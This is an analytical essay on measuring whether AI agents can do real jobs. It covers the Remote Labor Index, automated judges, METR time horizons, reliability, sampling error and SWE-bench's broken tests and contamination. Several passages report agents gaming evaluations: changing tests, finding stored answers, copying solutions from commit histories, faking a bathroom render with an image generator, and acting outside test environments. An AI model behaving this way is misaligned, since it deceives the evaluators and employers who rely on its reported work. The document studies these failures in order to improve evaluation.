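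Pairwise comparisons are good for tracking progress when agents can't yet finish the work. Their main limitation is that a deliverable can win and still be useless. An employer choosing between two agents would first want to know whether either can do the job.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When RLI came out in October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, with 6 of 240 projects accepted (2.5%). Those projects were worth $1,720 of the benchmark's $143,991, so weighting projects by price lowers the score to 1.2%. Agents succeeded mostly at producing audio, images, reports and simple data visualizations.

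By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before graders could evaluate the rest. The earlier figure corresponds to 35 acceptable deliverables, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects. The later figure matches 38 acceptable deliverables out of 240, which suggests that graders eventually accepted three of the 22.

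In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, takes the 41.3% figure from the benchmark's leaderboard of November 10. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) attributes it to comparisons Anthropic published on November 9. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figure calls for somewhat more caution than the July results, which the Center for AI Safety published itself.

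Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for the automation rate, which is based on 240 projects. If the projects are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 20%, and the interval around 41.3% from about 35% to 47%. The rise between July and November is therefore much too large to be sampling error. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra amounts to one project, which is too small a difference to show which model is better.

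The score has risen since 2025 partly because the models are better and partly because the July agents had stronger scaffolds and larger budgets. Grading may also have become harder. In 2025, graders could settle many cases within minutes because a file was corrupt or a video was truncated. Checking all 99 acceptable deliverables by hand is a much bigger job, and many more projects are likely to fall close to the line between grades 1 and 2.

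### Replacing the graders with an AI

An automated judge, an AI model that grades in place of a human, would remove most of the cost. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for RLI. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable.

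The team calibrated this judge on four older agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of the agents' combined work, and the team adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. They then applied the judge, with that threshold, to two newer models that were not used in the calibration.

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge | Ratio |
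| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four older agents | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

If the human grades are correct, these figures set a minimum for how often the judge accepted bad work. Humans accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work. Even if the judge accepted all of that, it must also have accepted another 11.65% that humans rejected, which is 12% of GPT-5.5's failures. The judge accepted about 3% of the older agents' work, so it can't have accepted more than about 3% of their failures. It was therefore at least four times as likely to accept a failure from GPT-5.5 as one from the older agents.

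This is why the calibration didn't hold. The threshold was set so that the judge accepted as much work as the humans did, when most of that work was conspicuously bad. That did not make the judge able to detect the more convincing failures of a better model. Dividing future scores by 2.9 would not solve the problem, because the error was already different for Opus 4.8 and could change again with the next model.

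The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means identical rankings, and it correctly placed both new models well above the old ones. That makes it useful for checking whether a new version of a model has improved, although the experiment named only six models, which is few for a correlation. The gaps between the judge's scores were unreliable even where the order was right. Human graders put Opus 4.8 about two percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5, while the judge put it less than one point ahead.

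### The faked bathroom

The Center for AI Safety illustrates the cause with an architecture project. The client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture options, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render should be a picture of a 3D model, so that the client sees what the architect has designed. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface textures.

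A judge that looks only at the picture will rate the work highly. To discover the fake, it has to open the 3D project in the right software, move around the model and notice that it doesn't match the picture. AI agents are still weak at this kind of work, so the Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the agents it grades. This explanation fits the example well and implies that judges should improve as agents get better at using professional software, though the work they grade will also become more convincing.

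The new scaffold may be a second cause. The July agents worked in a loop with an AI critic, which sent each deliverable back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Work that one AI reviewer has approved could easily be the kind that another grades highly. If so, part of the inflation in the judge's grades came from the scaffold and would have appeared even if the models' underlying skill had not changed. Running the new models without the critic and grading the results both ways would separate the two explanations.

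### Biases in automated judges

The bathroom is a case of bias toward polish, where a judge gives too much weight to appearance. AI judges may also prefer longer work, or work by models from their own family. These biases are easy to mistake for judgments of quality, because better models often produce longer and better-looking work.

In RLI's experiment, the judge was too generous to both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so favoritism toward one company's models can't explain the whole error. Such favoritism could still have contributed to the difference between 2.9 and 2.3. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

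Researchers can test for each bias directly. They can pad a report with repetition to test for length bias, or give an incorrect analysis a professional layout to test for polish bias, and see whether the grade rises. To test for family preference, they can have judges from several companies grade the same deliverables and compare each judge's grades with those of human experts. Even if a judge passes these tests on last year's models, researchers would need to repeat them on this year's, for the same reason that RLI's threshold stopped working.

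OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for them. A rate of agreement doesn't show which way the errors go, and if they all favor the AI, even a small disagreement can make a large difference to an automation rate.

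Different grading methods can also favor different models. thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 remains ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge evaluates the deliverable. On RLI, Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. The tests use different assignments, so the judges may not explain the reversal, but it is a reason not to assume that one test's ranking will hold in another.

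For now, the most practical approach is probably to combine programs, an automated judge and human experts. Programs can reject files that don't open, the judge can track progress between versions, and the experts can grade a random sample that includes both work the judge accepted and work it rejected. The experts' grades become more important if an agent's developers can see the judge's verdicts, because the developers can then raise the agent's score by learning what the judge overlooks.

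## Setting the pass mark: human comparison, time, reliability and resources

Even with accurate grades, someone has to decide what score counts as competent. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to rate AI models' answers to text-based tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see each answer. A 7 means that the answer is just about sufficient without edits, an 8 that it is of average quality, and a 9 that it is superior. For a task that takes a person an hour, the researchers' fitted curves give success rates of about 63% if the pass mark is 7, 52% if it is 8 and 28% if it is 9. (The sample includes many small and old models, so these rates say little about current systems.)

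### Which human, and under what conditions

Which humans a model is compared with matters as much as the pass mark. GDPval uses experts who average 14 years in their occupation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, hires contractors with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended highly ranked universities. They are skilled but new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who has maintained a codebase for years might need twenty minutes for a repair that takes a contractor two hours, because the contractor spends most of that time reading. An agent that matches the contractor could still be much worse than the engineer.

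*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards Epoch expects of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the rubric. This test compares models with insiders, and a capable newcomer might also score well below 100%. Without a newcomer's score on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the models' shortfall comes from a lack of skill and how much from not knowing how Epoch works.

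RLI compares agents' work on each project with one paid freelancer's deliverable, but these deliverables are not a random sample. According to Scale Labs, the team started with 550 projects and kept 240 after filtering for completeness, reproducibility and professional quality. The agents' work was not filtered this way. An ordinary freelancer would probably also fail to match the reference deliverable on some projects, so a pass mark of 100% is too high for "as good as a professional".

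One way to find the right standard is to hire a second freelancer for each project and have graders score that work the same way. If the second freelancers matched the reference on 80% of projects, an agent with an automation rate of 41.3% would succeed about half as often as a typical professional. If they matched it on only 45%, the agent would succeed almost as often as they did. For GDPval's comparisons, the natural reference point is 50%, because two equally good professionals would each win half of them, ignoring ties.

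Several professionals should therefore attempt the tasks in a job test, with the same brief, files and tools as the agent. For a large codebase, it would be worth testing one group that knows the code and one that doesn't. Whether the professionals may use AI depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to compare machine and human ability should not allow it. An employer would want to know whether the agent does better than an engineer who uses AI every day.

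The result also depends on how the human baseline is measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, reports that METR paid people extra for speed or success. Participants failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, whereas the models had no time limit. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, while the ordinary average would be five.

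Leaving out the failures can have a larger effect. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish in six hours, and the other three are still working when the eight hours run out. The recorded length is six hours, although most of the group needed more than eight. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and a model that completes them look less capable. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short overall, because a professional doing equivalent work would have more context. These errors are in opposite directions, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel.

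### METR's time horizon

METR combines task length and success rate into one number, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

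To find the horizon, METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one six times. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% time horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and *P* is 1/2. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty.

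METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks make a good worked example. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the figure in the title of the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 in the model's favor, so (27/289)^*k* must equal 1/4, with both times in minutes. That gives

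*k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

Each doubling of the task length therefore divides the odds of success by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. For an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so *P* is 1/2.35, or 43%. The same curve gives these values at other lengths:

| Task length for a skilled human | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
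| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The last row is unreliable. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so even the 43% is at the edge of the data, and the 22% is extrapolated well beyond it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place, and noted that many of the longer tasks were cybersecurity exercises. Training on such exercises could raise a model's time horizon without improving its other work as much.

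A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot be trusted with every two-hour task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run.

### Where the measurements stand

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's original study found that it had doubled roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set of tasks and reports a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The same calculation with the old tasks gave 109 days, so the measured rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it added without rigid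 selection criteria.

The new set has 31 tasks that take a person an estimated eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, few are left to show where its success rate would drop to half, and the estimate of that point depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

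This makes the results sensitive to technical decisions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

The most capable current agents are therefore beyond the range that METR can measure well. In August 2026 its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon, and the last model it had added was still Mythos Preview. METR was among the outside groups that tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives no time horizon for it. An exact figure for one of these models, such as 30 hours, would mean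 little until METR has enough longer tasks with reliable human times.

### Why longer work is not always harder

The time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. It decided against using time horizons for the index and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

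Mertens and colleagues found a nearly flat relationship between task length and success in a much larger sample, with over 17,000 ratings of answers to more than 3,000 text-based tasks. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate from 60% to about 52%. On Opus 4.5's curve, the same increase would lower it from 60% to 28%. Success fell clearly with length in about a quarter of the job families they studied, and in the rest they could not distinguish the slope from zero.

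One explanation is that long software tasks tend to have steps that depend on each other. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete ten steps in 82% of attempts but fifty steps in only 36%. METR also selects for such tasks by counting work as one task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is a debugging job in which each repair reveals a new problem.

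A freelance project can take a long time without requiring a long chain of reasoning. An illustrator may need days to draw something that an image generator produces in a minute. The Center for AI Safety gives digital art and coding as examples of work that takes a person hours and current models minutes. It also gives examples of work that a skilled person can do quickly but the models still can't do, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game.

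Mixing such different kinds of work can hide a decline in success on longer projects within each kind. Suppose an agent completes 50% of short coding projects and 25% of long ones, but only 10% of short music transcriptions and 5% of long ones. If 80% of the short projects are transcriptions and 80% of the long projects are coding, the agent completes 18% of the short projects and 21% of the long ones. Its overall success rate is higher on long projects, even though its rate for each kind of work is half what it is on short ones.

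The flat curves also have weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues had to rely on freelancers' reports of how long each project took, and Mertens and colleagues asked the people who rated the answers how long the tasks take. If people misjudge the time, some short tasks are classed as long and some long ones as short, which makes any slope look flatter. METR, by contrast, timed most of its tasks. RLI also has few successes to compare across project lengths, since its best agent in the July results completed 38 projects. Still, a slope as steep as Opus 4.5's would probably be visible, because an agent with that slope that completed 30% of two-hour projects would complete only about 6% of fifty-hour ones.

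On a flat curve, the time horizon also becomes almost meaningless. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, raising the success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks of a given length would multiply the 50% horizon by about 100, compared with about three on Opus 4.5's curve. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable measure for a software engineer's tasks, where METR has evidence for the slope. For educational content, it would be safer to report success rates separately for each type of product, such as a worksheet or an animated lesson, until someone shows that task length predicts failure.

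### Reliability over many tasks

An employee does tasks in sequence, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. If an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and its failures are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With an 80% success rate, the chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance of completing all 20, the agent would need to succeed on 99.7% of individual tasks.

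Current tests are poor at measuring success rates as high as 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable at that level.

Failures are often not independent, as GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours show. An agent that always succeeds at 19 kinds of task and always fails at a twentieth will complete 95% of a set containing one of each, but never the whole set. Its employer will soon notice which kind it fails at and give those tasks to a person. If the agent instead failed at a random 5% of tasks, somebody would have to check all its work. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore save an employer very different amounts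 of work, and a test needs to repeat each task to tell them apart.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) did this with 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. That works out at three runs per task, so the task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures. The other two must belong to one or two other tasks, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its score is therefore 95% if a task needs only one successful run, 92% if all runs are averaged, and 86–90% if a task must be passed every time. If failures had been independent, three attempts per task at a 92% pass rate would almost certainly have solved all 21.

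When judging competence at a job, it is fair to compare a system's average run with people's work, since people also get one chance at most assignments. The share of tasks the system passes every time is more useful to an employer who wants to stop checking its work. Professionals also make mistakes, so testers should give them a series of tasks instead of assuming they would get all 20 right.

### Sampling error

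A score also depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives the margin of about 6 points either way on Claude Fable 5.2's RLI score. Halving that margin would take four times as many projects, and a margin of 2 points would take more than 2,300 projects. The formula doesn't account for the kinds of work that the designers left out.

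The margin of error is much wider for a single job. RLI's 23 categories average about ten projects each. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a margin of roughly 31 percentage points, compared with about 18 for GDPval's 30 tasks per occupation. Both benchmarks can show whether agents are improving across the economy, but neither has enough tasks to show that an agent is competent in a particular occupation unless it scores far above the pass mark.

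Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an agent passes 26 of 30 tasks, or 87%. A 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 70% to 95%, so the agent's true success rate could easily be below the mark. The agent would have to pass 29 tasks for the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%. The designers should decide before the test whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to exceed the mark, because otherwise they could choose the rule that favors the agent.

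Repeating each task doesn't solve this problem. Six runs on each of 14 tasks produce 84 results, but those results cover only 14 pieces of work. More runs give a better estimate of how reliably the agent does those tasks, but measuring how well it does the rest of the job requires new tasks.

### Time, money and attempts

Agents' scores depend on the resources they get. In the original RLI, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50 ($150 for Claude Fable 5), and it provided a powerful graphics processor for work that needed one. The agents worked on a virtual Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and they could click and type in these programs as well as write code.

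The Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough to avoid cutting off too many projects. Fable 5 got three times as much money as Claude Opus 4.8 because its developer charged more for the same amount of text. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but it doesn't compare them at equal cost. Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects, and the results don't show what Opus 4.8 would have done with $150.

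The budgets also show what an accepted project could cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 in computing. For Opus 4.8, with a $50 budget and an 8.3% success rate, the figure is about $600. The freelancers' median price was $200. The actual computing costs were lower because many projects didn't reach the limit, but these estimates exclude the time a client would spend finding the acceptable deliverables among the others. An agent with a 90% success rate and the same $150 limit would cost at most $167 per acceptable deliverable, so higher reliability alone would greatly reduce the cost.

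Part of the July budget went to the AI critic that sent work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added it because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. This seems fair as long as the critic sees only what a colleague would see. Access to the professional's deliverable or the final grades would give the agent help it would not have on a real commission.

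An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This only helps if somebody can pick out a successful attempt. A software engineer's tests can sometimes do that with little effort, so an agent could reasonably make ten attempts and submit one that passes. For an educational video, a person would have to watch all ten and judge which would teach best. A fair rule would let the agent make as many attempts as its budget allows, provided that it chooses one deliverable itself and the evaluation counts the cost of every attempt.

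### Passes the agent did not earn

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by changing the tests that check their code or finding the stored answer. AI researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks by its staff. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.

Testers still have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on that decision, and did not consider the figures robust. To see why the decision matters so much, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks. It passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating, and fails 30. To convert these results into time horizons, assume that the agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's.

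| How the test scores cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure | 50% | 4 hours |
| By leaving out the run | 62.5% | About 10 hours |
| As a success | 70% | About 17 hours |

Leaving out a run in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on that task as on the others, but it may have cheated because it couldn't find an honest solution. Scoring the run as a failure could underrate the agent, which might have been able to do the work if cheating had been impossible. For a claim about competence at a job, failure is the better score, because an employer who discovered the cheating would reject the work. A researcher who wants to know what the agent could do under supervision should close the loophole and run the task again.

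Agents being tested have also acted outside the test environment, so testers need to review what an agent did as well as what it delivered.

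## Software engineering: tasks in a large existing codebase

Software engineering has more benchmarks than the other two jobs, and the most realistic ones use code that people wrote for their own purposes over many years. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, for example, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects that range from 148,000 to 3.8 million lines of code. An engineer can't read a whole project of that size before starting, and some of what they need to know isn't in the code.

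Suppose a customer complains that an invoice is one cent too high. An engineer finds the function that rounds prices and could correct it in a minute. But a tax report elsewhere in the program calls the same function, so the correction would change its totals too. A bank that the company used in 2019 may have required the odd rounding, and the only person who would remember has left. All other price calculations go through one shared module, by a convention that nobody wrote down, so a fix made elsewhere will confuse the next engineer. It is also unclear from the complaint whether the engineer should correct invoices already sent.

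The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, mostly tests bug fixing. Engineers also investigate what causes bugs, add features, refactor code (reorganize it without changing what it does), migrate it to another language or a newer library, write tests, and answer colleagues' questions about how the code works.

### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Whoever resolves an issue submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, usually with tests that check it. SWE-bench reuses this material:

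1. The designers find a resolved issue and the pull request that resolved it.
2. They restore the repository, the project's full set of files, to its state just before the fix.
3. The agent gets the repository and the text of the issue, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch.
4. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One group failed on the old code and must now pass, to confirm that the patch fixes the problem. The other group passed on the old code and must still pass, to confirm that nothing else broke. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives their names as FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS.
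5. The agent solves the problem only if every test in both groups passes.

This is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it. However, the tests come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular solution. In one problem, users want a tool that draws diagrams of programs to show the type of each variable. The engineer who added this feature put part of the code in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name isn't in the issue, so an agent that calls its function anything else will fail, even if its diagrams are correct.

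### From 2% to 96%

The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set reached 80.9% by February 2026, and the data company Mercor now lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.9%. The early and late figures come from different sets of problems, and the first models had much simpler scaffolds, but the improvement is still very large.

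The meaning of a 95.9% score is less clear. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including 35.5% where the tests required specific details such as a function name and 18.8% where the tests checked for functionality the issue didn't mention. One issue in the second group describes a single mistake in a mathematical function, but the original pull request fixed three mistakes and the tests check all three.

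The audit covered the problems where flaws were most likely, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If these were all impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%. Fable 5 fails only about 20 problems, so it must pass at least 60 of the 82. It may sometimes guess what the tests require, but it may also have seen the answers.

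OpenAI found strong evidence that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both an issue and its fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is hard to tell how much contamination raises the scores.

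GPT-5.2 solved a problem in Django, a framework for building websites, even though the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't mention. Its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Such recall is not always cheating, since a human expert on Django might have done the same and knowledge of popular software is useful at work. But a score that depends on this knowledge overstates how well the agent would do on an employer's private codebase, which will not have been in the training data.

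Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified and kept them private. All five models that it lists do worse on them:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Mercor's private tasks | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | 11.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | 17.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 70.7% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 67.3% | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 63.3% | 25.2 |

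The new tasks may be harder, which would explain a general drop but not so easily why Opus 4.8 falls from third place to last. Contamination is one possible reason, although Mercor sells evaluation data to AI developers and has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable.

### The same flaws in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

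In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken (34.1%). The filter may have missed other broken tasks. An earlier audit by one person, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

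Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests are so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers judged that this affected 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks have tests that are too strict, or instructions that are too vague or misleading. If an agent could never pass those, the highest possible score would be roughly 75–77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. As with SWE-bench Verified, models are passing tasks that they should not be able to pass from the instructions alone.

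Models can sometimes pass a coding test by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Strict tests lower scores, while contamination and incomplete tests raise them, so a model that scores 80% could be better or worse than its score indicates. OpenAI attributes these problems to the source material. People wrote the issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over a long discussion, and a benchmark that keeps only the first post and the final tests omits the discussion in which they agreed on what to do.

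### Requests that leave things out

Even a clear GitHub issue is not how developers usually ask an agent for help. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrote benchmark problems to resemble the messages developers send to coding assistants, and argues that the formal wording of GitHub issues makes agents look better than they are. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made vague versions of SWE-bench Verified problems and tested agents with and without a chance to ask questions. It found that stronger models made better use of the answers. *SWE-Journey* (2026) spreads a long task over many turns of conversation with simulated users modeled on real interactions.

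Senior SWE-Bench gives the agent each task in one short message. In one task, a database's backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the system, even though nothing crashes and customers still get their data. The agent has to find out why and fix it. The message is 549 characters long and mentions no function names. Snorkel AI contrasts it with a SWE-bench Pro task whose 5,888-character instructions spell out the required behavior and the functions to write. These examples are hand-picked, but the median instruction in Senior SWE-Bench is 31% as long as in SWE-bench Pro.

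Solutions to vague requests are harder to grade because the tests can't assume how the agent will solve the problem. For new features, Senior SWE-Bench uses an AI agent to write tests to suit each solution, following a human expert's instructions. Its designers check that this test-writing agent accepts the reference solution and rejects unchanged code, each three times out of three. This rules out the worst errors but doesn't show that the test-writing agent can detect a subtle mistake in a plausible solution, the kind of work that fooled the Remote Labor Index's automated judge.

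Claude Opus 5.5 has the best overall result. It produces a working solution in 61.8% of runs, but only 39.3% of runs also meet the benchmark's quality standards. More than a third of its working solutions fail those standards because they contain unnecessary code, don't follow the project's conventions, or are clearly worse than the expert's version. GPT-6 Astra is close behind, with 60% and 36.8%. Two AI models judge quality, so the quality figures are less certain than the test results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found the same kind of gap with older agents, which often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes.

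Half of the 100 tasks are private, so their instructions and tests are unpublished. But the projects are open source, so the engineers' original solutions are public and could end up in training data.

### Refactoring, testing and the rest of the job

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests three activities that SWE-bench barely covers, with 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks.

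In one refactoring task, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into its own function. The existing tests check that deletion still works. A rubric then checks whether the rest of the program calls the new function and whether the agent removed four lines that are no longer needed. On a common scaffold, models pass the tests on 65–75% of tasks, but even the best meet all the essential rubric items on only about 55%. They often fail to delete the old copy of the code, or they update only some of the places that use it.

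Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard ranks Claude Fable 5 first for refactoring, with a score of 54.76% and a margin of error of 6.76 points. The margin is about right for 210 independent runs, but these were three runs on each of 70 tasks, so the margin for refactoring work in general could be as wide as 12 points. The judge is also a Claude model, which may favor its own family.

In the test-writing tasks, agents often produce tests that look thorough but still pass when the code is broken. Such tests give false confidence to engineers who rely on them. Writing more tests doesn't help. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that the leading model on the common scaffold wrote the fewest. The best scores were in the mid-40s when the full benchmark came out in May 2026.

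When answering questions about a codebase, Claude models tended to reason from the code without running it, even when the question required evidence from a running program. GPT models ran experiments but left parts of the question unanswered. The highest score for these questions on Mercor's *SWE Atlas* page is 52.7%. Siegel found that, across all three kinds of work, models were two to three times more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts than to succeed in all three.

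Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues (2026) created APEX-SWE to test work that involves running systems. In integration tasks, the agent must connect several services so that they work together. In observability tasks, it must diagnose a failure from logs and similar records, then repair it. The best score rose from 41.5% in March 2026 to 65.5% by June, when Mercor published *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* now ranks Gemini 4 Argon first for integration, with 71.3%, and Opus 5.5 first for observability, with 69.8%.

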